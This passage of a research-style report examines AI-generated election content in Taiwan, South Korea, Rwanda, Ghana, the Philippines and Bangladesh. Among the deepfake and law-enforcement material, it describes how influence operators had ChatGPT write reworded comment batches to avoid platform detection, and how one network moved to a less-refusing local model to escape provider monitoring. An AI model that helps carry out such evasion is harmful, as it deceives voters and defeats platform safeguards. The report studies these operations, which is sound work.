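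A dispute in July 2026 illustrates that problem. Wei Chun-yu, a former KMT director who makes satirical videos, released one that used a voice very like President Lai's to make Lai appear to say he was benzopyrene, a carcinogen found in contaminated cooking oil. Hardly anyone could have taken this for a real speech. Within two days police visited Wei, who says they asked whether he would take the video down. The police say they were only checking facts. The Presidential Office argued that the law protects parody but not the unauthorised use of someone's voice, and the KMT accused the government of attempted censorship. The video appeared 127 days before the local elections, in which Lai was not a candidate, so the removal procedure would not have applied.

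Prosecutors in Taiwan have pursued people who spread forgeries. Ripple's *男子涉散布沈伯洋深偽音檔 桃檢拘提聲押* reported that in October 2026 prosecutors arrested a man suspected of distributing deepfake audio of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, and asked a court to detain him. According to Ripple's *轉傳抹黑沈伯洋深偽片 鄭男遭訴求刑1年*, prosecutors sought a year in prison for another man who had forwarded a deepfake video of Shen. Such cases may deter people in Taiwan from sharing forgeries, but they have little effect on forgers in mainland China.

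### GoLaxy: what it planned and what anyone has seen it do

GoLaxy, known in Chinese as Zhongke Tianji, is a Chinese company that develops AI tools for influence campaigns. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee publicised its internal documents, which describe a system that collects people's social media posts, profiles each person, writes messages to suit the profile and delivers them through fake accounts that adapt to the replies. Unlike ordinary propaganda, the system would send different messages to people with different worries, each apparently from a sympathetic stranger.

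The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build. They are weaker evidence of the work they mention in Hong Kong and Taiwan, because a contractor has reasons to overstate its record and the company has denied running a bot network or working on elections. OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Personas to Interfere in Taiwan Elections* (2025), a machine-written summary of news reports, goes further, connecting the company's fake personas to Taiwan's 2026 and 2028 elections.

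The Vanderbilt team and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese organisation that studies Chinese influence operations, searched for such activity in October and November 2026 by comparing accounts' word choice, tone and language patterns with those of human users. *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), Webindia123's summary of a New York Times report, says they found networks of fake personas but no evidence that anyone was sending messages tailored to individual people. Such messages may still have been sent. They are hard to detect because each one may reach only a few people, and some may arrive in private chats that researchers cannot search.

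### The local elections of November 2026

Some of the personas the team found posted provocative AI-generated images on Instagram for months, then introduced politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, as the elections approached. Others wrote about food, animals and celebrities before praising unification with China. Some pretended to support the DPP while interacting with pro-China accounts. The researchers called certain accounts "cyberborgs" because they combined AI-generated pictures with posts by human operators. In Ghana and the Philippines, by contrast, language models wrote the comments.

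The most visible material was video. The fact-checking team BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter found more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP, most of which carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) reports that the videos had gathered tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the vote.

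The most widely shared video put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) reported that fact-checkers had confirmed it was a deepfake. Shen denied the allegation and took legal action. Other videos falsely claimed that Lai held a US green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, or put him in a McDonald's uniform. Some flattered KMT candidates. In one, Ko Chih-en, the party's candidate in Kaohsiung, fought Shen in a classroom. The network mixed forgeries that viewers might believe with open mockery.

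The investigators connected some of the accounts to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had already accused of influence operations. Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan used simplified characters or showed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. They also posted mainly during office hours, which suggests paid staff but does not show whether those staff worked in Taiwan or on the mainland, because the two share a time zone. The company link is the strongest clue, though it relies partly on an accusation by the Taiwanese government, whose ruling party was the target.

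AsiaOne reports that Taiwanese officials identified about 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, which drew 2.35 million interactions, or about 1,100 per video. The officials also flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta. Of the 2,400 accounts covered in one government report, 74% gave China as their location. The accounts fell into 27 clusters, each made up of accounts with similar names but different numbers, a sign that they were created in bulk.

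Meta removed the accounts but disputed their importance. It said none had posted about the election, most had no followers, and its systems had already disabled many. An official had told Reuters about accounts that posed as ordinary Taiwanese interested in fortune-telling, then attacked the government and said they would not vote. Both descriptions could be accurate if the official meant other accounts, or if Meta removed these before their operators used them.

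The number of accounts is a poor guide to reach. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported that, according to Doublethink Lab, posts from 100 suspected accounts attracted more than 25 million views. That total, which includes repeat views, exceeds Taiwan's population of about 23 million. If these accounts also posted about food and pets, some of the views were of nonpolitical posts.

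| | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | No published total | Over 2,150 in the government's count, over 500 in the BBC's |
| Largest reach figure for synthetic content | None published | Tens of millions of views |
| Fake accounts reported | Over 800 on Facebook | Nearly 2,700 on Threads |
| Typical methods | Cloned voice, AI presenters, memes | Face swaps, mocking videos, personas built up over months |

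The increase is probably real, because video became much easier to make, but the table is not enough to estimate its size. The 2026 counts come from longer searches by more organisations, and the two video totals may overlap. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports a larger official figure from the National Security Bureau, over 2.5 million disputed or false items from China in nine months, up about 48%. That figure is even less useful here because it covers false information of every kind.

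Older methods such as content farms, websites that mass-produce articles, also survived. FPRI (2026), a US think tank, reports that China relied on them less from the 2022 local elections onwards because platforms had become better at stopping them. But SETN's *北京介選又出招！設內容農場、臉書粉專 冒用台灣學者名義發文* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Taiwanese security officials found content farms and Facebook pages that published columns under the names of dozens of real Taiwanese scholars.

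Officials now describe the aim as making people "turn against each other", lose faith in democracy and stay at home on election day. Experts cited in *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) likewise say disinformation can erode trust without changing votes. That is plausible, but harder to disprove than a claim about votes, because no election result could count against it. Testing it would require surveying the same people repeatedly and recording which accounts and videos each had seen.

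## South Korea, 2024 to 2026: a 90-day ban on campaign deepfakes

In December 2023 South Korea's National Assembly made it a crime to campaign with realistic AI-made material in the 90 days before an election, even if the material is truthful and labelled. The rule is much broader than the removal procedure that Taiwan's lawmakers created the same year, which no candidate had used by May 2026. South Korea's National Election Commission (NEC) has since asked websites and platforms to delete more than 21,000 posts over three elections.

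### From "AI Yoon" to a ban

During the 2022 presidential race, the conservative People Power Party published videos of "AI Yoon", an avatar of its candidate Yoon Suk Yeol that gave cheeky answers to submitted questions. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), the series was popular with voters in their twenties and thirties. The commission's guidance for the 2022 elections, reported by the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, let campaigns use deepfake videos if they labelled them and avoided falsehood and slander.

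Calls for regulation grew that June, when some of the party's local election candidates used an avatar of Yoon, by then president, to make it look as if he had endorsed them. The commission could do little because the election law set no penalty.

A parliamentary committee took up campaign deepfakes in November 2023. Its members first leaned towards allowing AI-generated material with clear labels, and discussed how it might cut campaign costs. Jang Dong-hyeok, a People Power Party member of the committee, then argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. The members compromised by banning the material completely in the 90 days before an election and requiring labels at other times. They had looked at California's 60-day restriction, but took the 90-day figure from a Korean rule that stops legislators publishing reports on their own work before an election.

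Foreign cases also influenced the debate. Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th* illustrated the new law with AI Yoon, videos of Joe Biden in the United States and the Slovak recording of Michal Šimečka. It reported that no major Korean case had emerged since 2022. The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, 72 days before that April's legislative election, so it did not cover the full 90 days.

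### What the ban covers

Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act applies to AI-generated sounds, images and videos that are hard to distinguish from reality. During the 90-day ban, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post them for campaigning. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, roughly $7,000 to $34,000. People who only share such material can also be prosecuted.

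In its casebook for the 2026 local elections, *정치관계법 사례예시집*, the commission explains how it interprets the article. When officials decide whether something looks real, they don't consider whether a viewer might spot the fake by studying it closely or by knowing about deepfakes. The table gives the commission's position on several kinds of material.

| Campaign material used in the last 90 days | Does the ban apply? |
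|---|---|
| Realistic AI video of a candidate, labelled as AI | Yes |
| Cartoon character speaking with a candidate's real voice | Yes, if viewers could mistake the scene as a whole for a real event |
| Text written by a chatbot, or a screenshot of it | No |
| Photograph retouched by hand in Photoshop | No, unless the editor used an AI feature |
| Realistic AI video urging people to vote, without favouring anyone | No |

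Neither a label nor the consent of the person shown is therefore a defence during the window. Before the window opens, a campaign may use realistic synthetic content if it attaches the required label, but a label does not excuse a false claim about a candidate. The article has no exception for satire, so a parody is safe only if it looks unreal. Under these rules, Prabowo Subianto's cartoon portrait in Indonesia would probably have been legal, while Imran Khan's labelled speech, released 53 days before Pakistan voted, could have been a crime. Brazil's electoral court has a narrower definition and a shorter window.

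In December 2025, a local branch of the commission issued the first fines, 5 million won each for two people, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). The offence was probably a missing label, since the minimum fine for breaking the 90-day ban is twice that amount.

### The commission's counts

| | April 2024, legislative | June 2025, presidential | June 2026, local |
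|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests | 388 | 10,510 | 10,319 by 27 May |
| Warnings | 1 by the day before the vote | No published split | 32 by 20 May |
| Complaints and referrals to investigators | None listed | At least 1 complaint | 2 complaints and 1 referral by 20 May |

The deletion totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*, and the 2026 figure from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. In 2024 the commission also issued two requests to comply with the law. It asked for the deletion of almost 73,000 other posts during that campaign, so deepfakes were a tiny part of its online work.

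Few of the people behind these posts faced any sanction. By 20 May 2026 the commission had made 8,832 deletion requests and taken 35 stronger measures, which it reserved for cases it considered intentional or malicious.

Deletion requests rose 27-fold between 2024 and 2025. AI tools improved over that period, and a trend for turning profile pictures into cartoons in the style of Japan's Studio Ghibli introduced many people to image generators. In April 2025 the commission cited the trend when it warned voters not to make AI images for campaigning.

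The commission also stepped up its monitoring by deploying a large staff and forming a special team that April, as Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election* reported. Since December 2025, a team of 440 has worked on false information and defamation. It uses Aegis, a detection program developed by the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. The public can also report election offences, and the commission pays up to 500 million won for information about offences it did not already know of.

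An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission increasingly depended on the detector because staff could not tell many videos from real footage by eye. That makes the detector's mistakes hard to catch. No error rates for Aegis on election posts appear to have been published, so outsiders cannot estimate how many of its flags are wrong. Staff also cannot see what people share in private group chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, so the counts exclude this material.

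The totals also depend on the length of the campaign. The 2025 election took place only 60 days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, so its 10,510 requests average about 175 a day. The 2026 window opened on 5 March, and the 10,319 requests up to 27 May average about 123 a day. The 2026 total was about to pass the 2025 figure, but the daily rate was lower, even though thousands of local contests were under way.

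Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports figures that the commission gave to Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party legislator, for the two elections of 2022 and those of 2024 and 2025. The total for deepfakes is 10,898, exactly the sum of the 2024 and 2025 counts. It includes none from 2022, the year of AI Yoon and the fake presidential endorsements, because the deepfake offence did not yet exist. Without a count from before the ban, nobody can compare the amount of synthetic content before and after it.

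### A fake news report in Ulsan

In February 2026 a Democratic Party politician seeking to become mayor of Nam, a district in the city of Ulsan, posted a video in the style of a television news report. It claimed that *TIME* magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. The report was invented, and AI had produced the newsreader's face and voice. The commission filed a criminal complaint on 9 February, and he withdrew from the race two weeks later. On 3 December, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that the Ulsan District Court had fined him 2 million won, about $1,400. A final fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence bars a person from standing for election for five years.

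The court convicted him of publishing a falsehood rather than of breaking the 90-day ban, because he had posted the video before the ban period began. The law sets a heavier penalty when the falsehood is in an unlabelled deepfake. The complaint against him was the first under this clause, though Korea JoongAng Daily called it the first since lawmakers added the deepfake provisions. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* describes an earlier complaint over deepfake campaigning, which the commission filed in May 2025. It concerned images of presidential candidates in prison uniforms, posted 35 times on online forums, and ten YouTube videos in which AI newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. During the same campaign, police had yet to charge anyone under the ban, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's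 presidential election*.

Press descriptions can also make prosecutions for deepfakes look more common than they are. In December 2026 prosecutors charged ten people over a "deepfake" affair in the campaign of Park Wan-su, governor of South Gyeongsang province. 정 (2026) reported in *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* that nine face charges over payments for making promotional videos and three over taking part as civil servants, with some facing both. Two days before the June 2026 vote, Seoul police said that eight of their roughly 300 election cases involved AI. The limitation period for offences in that election ended on 3 December 2026, so the number of prosecutions should be nearly final, but no national figure for deepfakes appears to be available.

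### Slow deletions and foreign platforms

In Jung's data, Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete an illegal post after a request, while foreign platforms took 13.6 days. The official campaign period in 2026 lasted 13 days, so a post that took the average time to delete on a foreign platform could have stayed online until after the campaign ended. The share of posts never deleted was 10.3% on X, 9.5% on Facebook and Instagram, and 7% on YouTube.

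These figures cover every kind of illegal election post, and most of the posts broke the rules on publishing opinion polls. Deepfakes may have been removed faster or more slowly than average. A few very late deletions could have raised the averages. The data cover foreign-owned platforms but do not show how many posts came from users abroad, whom Korean police would struggle to identify or charge.

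### The objections and the courts

On 1 October 2025, the digital rights group Open Net Korea asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban. Open Net (2025) objects that the ban does not distinguish true content from false, or fact from opinion. A voter could break it with a realistic reconstruction of a real event, a satirical video of a candidate's misconduct, or an invented face used to campaign anonymously for fear of reprisals. The group also argues that the offence of publishing falsehoods already covered harmful deepfakes, as the commission had said before 2023. The Ulsan conviction supports this argument, since the politician's claim about *TIME* would have been just as false on a printed leaflet.

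The best defense of the ban is that it lets officials act faster. To act against a falsehood, they must first establish that it is false, which is hard with a fake like the Slovak recording. Under the ban, they need only decide that AI made the material, that it looks real and that somebody is using it to campaign. Supporters can add that cartoons, written text and ordinary editing remain legal, which leaves satirists plenty of room.

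After meeting the commission in April 2025, the industry body for Korean web portals announced that any possibility of misleading voters would count as a violation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why they interfere with posts made "out of fan support". Some politicians complain that the ban rules out a cheap way of campaigning and that policing everything supporters make is unrealistic.

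The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on Open Net's complaint. Two other judgments suggest the ban could be vulnerable. In one, on 26 November 2026, the court struck down a former ban on distributing documents meant to influence an election in the 180 days before the vote, Segye Ilbo reported. The judges found the restriction excessive, which is also Open Net's main objection to the deepfake ban. But the ruling concerned wording that parliament had replaced in 2023, and the government could argue that a realistic fake misleads people in a way that a leaflet does not.

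In December 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against an election commission that had ordered the removal of posts from Womad, a women's online forum. According to Open Net's *Victory for Free Speech* (2026), the commission had treated the posts as illegal disparagement of a gender, but the judges required a direct link to a candidate and a clear intention to influence the result. The case involved no deepfake, but it shows how slowly a court can correct a wrongful deletion. The judgment dates the commission's request to 13 April 2020, two days before that year's legislative election, and the ruling came more than five and a half years later.

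### Whether the ban reduces synthetic content

The ban probably has the most effect on parties and candidates, who campaign under their own names and can lose office over an election offence. The complaints and disputes reported in the press in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned individuals and unknown makers, and none involved a party openly publishing an avatar like AI Yoon during the 90-day window. The ban does not appear to deter anonymous users strongly, since the commission was still making about 200 new deletion requests a day in late May 2026, during the third election under the ban. The number might have been higher without the ban, but the commission's figures cannot show whether it would have been.

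The counts also do not measure exposure. One of the few public exposure figures is for an AI-generated picture from May 2026 that showed a man from behind, carrying shopping bags through a market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. He resembled the party's leader, Cho Kuk, who was standing in a parliamentary by-election. The image had thousands of views, so thousands of people may have seen it before his campaign denied making it. No published survey appears to measure how many South Korean voters saw a campaign deepfake in any of the three elections, or how many believed one.

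## Ghana 2024 and the Philippines 2025: comment networks written by language models

Text is the cheapest synthetic content to produce. In Rwanda, Ghana and the Philippines, people used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to write political posts for accounts that posed as ordinary citizens. Most of the posts praised one politician or insulted another. Ghana elected a president on 7 December 2024, and the Philippines held midterm elections on 12 May 2025.

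### From prompt to comment section

OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) gives the clearest account of the method, because the company could see what the Philippine operators typed. The operators first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long, in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Dozens of accounts posted the comments. The operators also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistics about the campaign, probably for their current client and future ones.

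Daepp and colleagues call batches of reworded comments like these AIPasta. Africa Confidential reports that X's tools flag identical wording, so rewording each post makes a network harder to catch.

OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) notes that reworded posts in a large batch start to resemble one another, because a short message on one theme allows only so many synonyms and sentence structures. *Rwanda Classified* (Hervada, 2025) describes posts from pro-government Rwandan accounts that began with a number, a sign that somebody had carelessly copied them from a generated list. One account published 40 posts on the same topic in 11 minutes. Its profile picture came from an Algerian actress's Instagram page, with the face altered.

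### Rwanda's 464 accounts

In May 2024 a group of news organisations led by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories published an investigation into the Rwandan government that covered the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali. Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which studies online influence operations, then noticed many hostile posts about the investigation on X. They identified at least 464 accounts flooding the discussion with support for President Paul Kagame.

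Morgan Wack, one of the researchers, wrote in *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (The Conversation, 2024) that the network had produced over 650,000 messages since January, or about 1,400 per account. Some still contained the operators' instructions to ChatGPT. The war in eastern Congo was the most common subject, but before the election of 15 July several accounts turned to promoting Kagame's candidacy. Kagame had won over 98% of the vote in 2017, and Wack considered another victory certain. Wack expected the posts to serve as evidence of the president's popularity rather than to win votes.

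The hub's findings helped OpenAI find and ban a set of ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda. OpenAI linked the accounts to individuals in the country but did not say that the government employed them. The operators opened new accounts, which OpenAI also banned, but Hervada found the network active again in early 2025 and still using AI.

### Two operations in Ghana

Ghana's governing New Patriotic Party nominated the vice president, Mahamudu Bawumia, to succeed the outgoing president, and his main opponent was John Mahama, a former president. *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* (Dimitriadis, 2024) reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found 171 fake accounts on X promoting Bawumia's party.

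Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024) reports that the accounts had been active since February. They praised Bawumia and called Mahama a drunkard, which he denied. The 171 accounts posted at regular intervals, often ten or more times a day and mostly between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.

NewsGuard ran posts from the accounts through Pangram Labs' text detector, which rated them "highly likely" to come from ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker than the instructions left in the Rwandan posts, because a detector can be wrong and regular posting hours show only that somebody scheduled the posts. NewsGuard sent its findings to X and OpenAI. By mid-November, when Rest of World published its article, X had suspended two of the 171 accounts and restricted two more.

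OpenAI also described a pro-Bawumia operation in *Covert influence operation* (2025) and connected it to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. It did not say who paid for the work or whether the 171 accounts were part of it. The operation centred on a website for a supposed youth initiative called "Empowering Ghana", whose contact page gave a street address in Australia. The operation used ChatGPT to write articles for the site and posts for its branded accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok and WhatsApp.

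Operators also used the model to generate 30 short comments at a time praising one of Bawumia's policies, and a single account would post all 30 under an "Empowering Ghana" post. Many of the Instagram posts therefore had 30 to 32 comments, and OpenAI estimated that no more than two on most of them were genuine. The Instagram account had around 900,000 followers, 54% of whom also followed the same account about Australian legislation, which suggests that somebody had bought the followers in bulk.

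OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts before the election, but the operators kept publishing on the website and social media pages until 8 December, the day after the vote. They may have had posts in reserve, written new ones by hand or used another model. Mahama won by about 15 percentage points.

### Operation High Five

Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won the Philippine presidency in 2022 with Sara Duterte as his running mate. The two later fell out, and the midterms became a contest between their camps, although neither was on the ballot. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Duterte's father, the former president Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to the International Criminal Court over killings in his campaign against drugs.

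The operation that OpenAI named High Five, partly for its many emojis, supported President Marcos. Starting in mid-February, its operators posted the same videos on five TikTok channels under different captions, and other accounts added generated comments. On Facebook, the operators commented under news reports from mainstream outlets such as ABS-CBN, which had no part in the scheme. The comments praised Marcos or mocked the vice president, sometimes calling her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in the *Shrek* films.

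OpenAI connected the activity to Comm&Sense Inc., a marketing company. The same ChatGPT accounts had also written commercial marketing material, as a public relations firm with several clients would. OpenAI did not identify the client, so its evidence does not show that Marcos or his government commissioned the comments.

Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* reported that Comm&Sense, based in Makati, near Manila, had not answered its request for comment. Neither the firm nor the president's office appears to have replied publicly since. Sara Duterte condemned the campaign and claimed that other companies were also working to discredit her before the 2028 presidential election, according to Manila Bulletin's *VP Sara slams anti-Duterte campaign using artificial intelligence* (2025).

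### The estimates of fake accounts

The most quoted figures from the campaign cover fake accounts, whether people or language models wrote their posts. They come from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells software for detecting such accounts and so benefits when the problem looks large. *Fake accounts drove praise of Duterte and now target Philippines election* (2025), a Reuters story published by TimesLIVE, gives three estimates.

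| Profiles that Cyabra examined on | Number | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| The elections, 1 January to 10 March | 2,154 | 37% |
| The coalition backed by the administration | 3,033 | About 45% |
| Rodrigo Duterte's arrest | 1,890 | About a third |

Cyabra told Reuters that 7% to 10% is typical for highly polarising subjects. It identifies fake accounts by their behaviour, such as simultaneous posting, and has published no error rates for these samples. If it had wrongly flagged 10% of genuine profiles and caught every fake, the true share of fakes in the first sample would still be 30%. The company's choice of profiles is a larger source of uncertainty, because a sample drawn from the busiest hashtags would contain a higher share of fakes than the whole discussion.

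In the figures for the arrest, fake accounts made up about a third of the profiles but wrote only about a quarter of the posts, some 1,300 of 5,500. They posted less on average than genuine users, so the figures are not evidence that they drowned out real accounts. Their posts drew about 7,000 likes, comments and shares. The widely repeated figure of 11.8 million views is an estimate of potential reach.

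Cyabra's *Fake Profiles Swarmed Philippines Elections* also claims that the campaign had a "real impact" on the elections, citing as evidence that over 30% of the online conversation supported Duterte. That share appears to include the fake profiles' own posts. Duterte also had many real supporters, and voters in Davao City elected him mayor while he was in detention.

The estimates also don't show how much of the text came from AI. Cyabra lists dozens of posts with identical or nearly identical wording as a sign of coordination, which points to copying rather than AI generation.

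Philippine journalists have found fake accounts by other means. *Rewriting reality* (2025), from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, describes more than 200 accounts that the news site PressOne.PH tracked, which smeared Marcos and supported Sara Duterte. It also describes a 3.7-million-peso operation (about $65,000) that the news site Rappler uncovered from internal documents, in which fake teachers and construction workers spread pro-Beijing messages. These findings confirm that networks of fake accounts operated in Philippine politics, but not that a third of accounts were fake.

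### The commission's rules

In September 2024, the Philippine Commission on Elections (Comelec) issued rules for the midterms. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024) required candidates and parties to register their official accounts, websites and podcasts by 13 December. The first version also required registration from any private person whose account existed mainly to promote or attack a candidate. The commission later dropped this requirement, PTV News reported in *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*.

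The disclosure rules did not change. Candidates and parties had to state in the campaign material itself that they had used AI, explain what the AI had altered and confirm that everyone depicted had consented. The notice on an image had to be at least as large as the image's largest text, and a recording had to include a spoken notice at the beginning and end. The guidelines set no format for written text, although the general duty to disclose covered all campaign material.

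The guidelines also prohibited anyone from using bots, fake accounts or "astroturf" groups (groups of invented supporters) to spread false or misleading information for or against a candidate or party, or about the election system. High Five's comments may have fallen outside this rule because they praised a president who was not standing and expressed opinions more than facts. The commission could argue that invented supporters are themselves false information, but it does not appear to have tested this in a published case. OpenAI released its findings more than three weeks after the vote, too late for the commission to act on them during the campaign.

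To enforce the guidelines, a task force could demand an explanation from the account holder, file a criminal complaint and ask platforms to remove content. In the days around the vote, the commission and two government agencies also used commercial software to search social media for viral falsehoods. Arizona State University's *Country Profile* credits this with significantly reducing the spread of harmful narratives, but gives no figures. International IDEA, the intergovernmental body that wrote the profile, relied mainly on interviews with the commission's own experts. The profile also says that electoral authorities in Bangladesh and the Maldives have consulted the commission about its rules.

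The rules have not been tested in a second nationwide election. A new law postponed the November 2026 village and youth council elections to 2028, according to *Comelec warns public against fake news on 2026 BSKE* (Damicog, 2026). In December 2026, the commission's chairman, George Garcia, called on Congress to pass a law against fake accounts and paid influencers, according to Radyo Pilipinas' *COMELEC, umaasa na magkaroon ng bagong batas Vs Pekeng accounts* (2026).

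### AI companies' threat reports as evidence

Much of what is known about High Five and "Empowering Ghana" comes from threat reports, in which an AI company describes accounts it has banned for misuse. Outsiders see only the finished posts, but the company also sees the prompts, the drafts and sometimes the invoice-style pitches. It can therefore match a comment on Facebook to the request that produced it, which is better proof of AI use than any detector provides.

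Readers cannot check most of OpenAI's account, because the company published screenshots and a description of each operation but no full set of prompts or posts, and did not explain the technical link to DigitSol or Comm&Sense. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish and has an interest in concluding that it stopped an operation before many people noticed. A later OpenAI report described a network, probably Chinese, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, an issue in which the company has a financial stake.

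Rwanda is the best-supported case because Clemson University researchers found the network from public posts and OpenAI then found the matching ChatGPT accounts. Clemson counted over 650,000 messages of all kinds from the network, while OpenAI confirmed only that its models had written thousands of the posts.

### Little engagement, many posts

None of the Rwandan or Philippine posts that OpenAI found had more than nine replies, likes or shares, and most of the Philippine comments had none. In Ghana, the 171 accounts mostly liked and reposted one another. The "Empowering Ghana" accounts on X and YouTube had about 1,500 followers each, and a typical post on X drew fewer than a few dozen reactions. OpenAI placed the Ghanaian and Philippine operations in category 2 of the six-category Breakout Scale, meaning that they were active on several platforms but showed little or no sign of spreading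 among real people.

Engagement is an incomplete measure of reach, since people read many comments without reacting. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a comparable American network of 686 accounts on X. The accounts posted over 130,000 replies to other people's posts and received only about 5,600 likes and reposts, roughly one for every 23 replies. But a typical reply had several dozen views, and at 30 views each, the replies would have had about 3.9 million views in total.

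Text written by a model can also reach many people when the account posting it already has an audience. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Runs ChatGPT-Powered Propaganda Farms to Target Africa* reports that one ChatGPT-written post on the X account of Rybar, a Russian military blog, had 150,000 views, which Rybar's following explains better than the wording does.

People who worry about comment networks argue that posting in volume can be effective even if nobody likes any of the posts, perhaps by influencing the platform's ranking system. The Rwandan accounts repeated the same few hashtags, and OpenAI saw some of them among the top ten trends on X in Rwanda. Other people were using the hashtags too, so the network may have added little. X could check this by recalculating the list without the network's posts.

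Mass posting can also make a subject hard to find. In the days after Forbidden Stories published its investigation, 44% of the posts carrying the hashtag #RwandaClassified came from the 464 accounts, according to Hervada. Wack believes the aim was to make the findings harder to locate. The accounts' share of what readers saw may have been smaller, because X may have ranked most of their posts low. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same search from many accounts every hour and recording how far down the first genuine post appears.

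The third possibility is that people judge a politician's popularity from the comments. Kwaku Krobea Asante, who coordinates the Ghana Fact-Checking Coalition, says in Fact-Check Ghana's *Inside the Hashtag Cold Wars* that organised campaigns create an illusion of widespread support. To test this, researchers could show randomly chosen people a news report with its genuine comments, show others the same report and comments with 30 generated ones added, and ask both groups how popular the politician is and how they would vote. People might revise their estimate of public opinion without changing their own vote. Experiments with chatbot conversations, like the one in Canada in 2025, do not answer the question, because reading a ten-word comment involves no back-and-forth.

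No such test appears to exist for any of these networks. The low engagement counts are good evidence that the posts did not spread from person to person, but weak evidence about whether they affected trends, search results or impressions of public opinion.

### Why investigators find fewer text networks

During the same Ghanaian campaign, supposedly leaked audio of Bawumia circulated, and PolitiFact reported that fact-checkers debunked a similar TikTok video, which has since disappeared from the platform. The person impersonated in a forged recording can deny it, but a post admiring Bawumia's "commitment to transforming Ghana" impersonates no public figure and makes no claim that a fact-checker could disprove.

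Generated comments are also harder to spot than generated videos. One viewer can notice that a video looks wrong and send it to a tipline, but a generated comment looks like any other until someone compares hundreds of them. A ten-word comment also contains little text for a detector to analyze. Researchers who searched for personas in Taiwan had to compare language patterns across many accounts.

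The networks that investigators find are therefore likely to be the careless ones. Wack called the Rwandan operation "sloppy" and attributed this to inexperience. A team that removed leftover instructions, varied its posting hours and built a real following would be harder to catch and might reach more people, so the engagement figures may understate what such networks can do.

Operators can also avoid the AI companies. In June 2024 the American network switched from OpenAI's technology to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. People can run Dolphin on their own computers without any company seeing the prompts. Linvill and Warren could identify the model only because it often added its name to the posts.

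## Bangladesh 2024 and 2026: widespread synthetic video with weak enforcement

Before Bangladesh's general election of 12 February 2026, synthetic videos showed invented citizens speaking, and some drew millions of views. The invented citizens who praised politicians in Ghana and the Philippines were only account names on short comments. Bangladesh had also voted on 7 January 2024, before realistic video became cheap to generate, so comparing the two elections shows how much changed in about two years.

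### Two candidates who had not withdrawn

The main opposition parties boycotted the 2024 election, leaving Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's Awami League without a serious rival. According to Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more*, people called it a "dummy vote". Some seats were still competitive. Just before polling, videos appeared to show two independent candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2, withdrawing and endorsing a rival, though neither had withdrawn.

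Raso's fact-check for the Bangladeshi disinformation research group Dismislab, *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, found that the maker of the Nigar video had used AI to animate a still picture from her Facebook profile and had added a voice. The lips did not match the words, and the voice did not sound like hers. Aman's *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* found that the two videos used very similar wording and that the Facebook pages spreading them had opened on the same day. This suggests that the videos had the same maker but does not show who it was.

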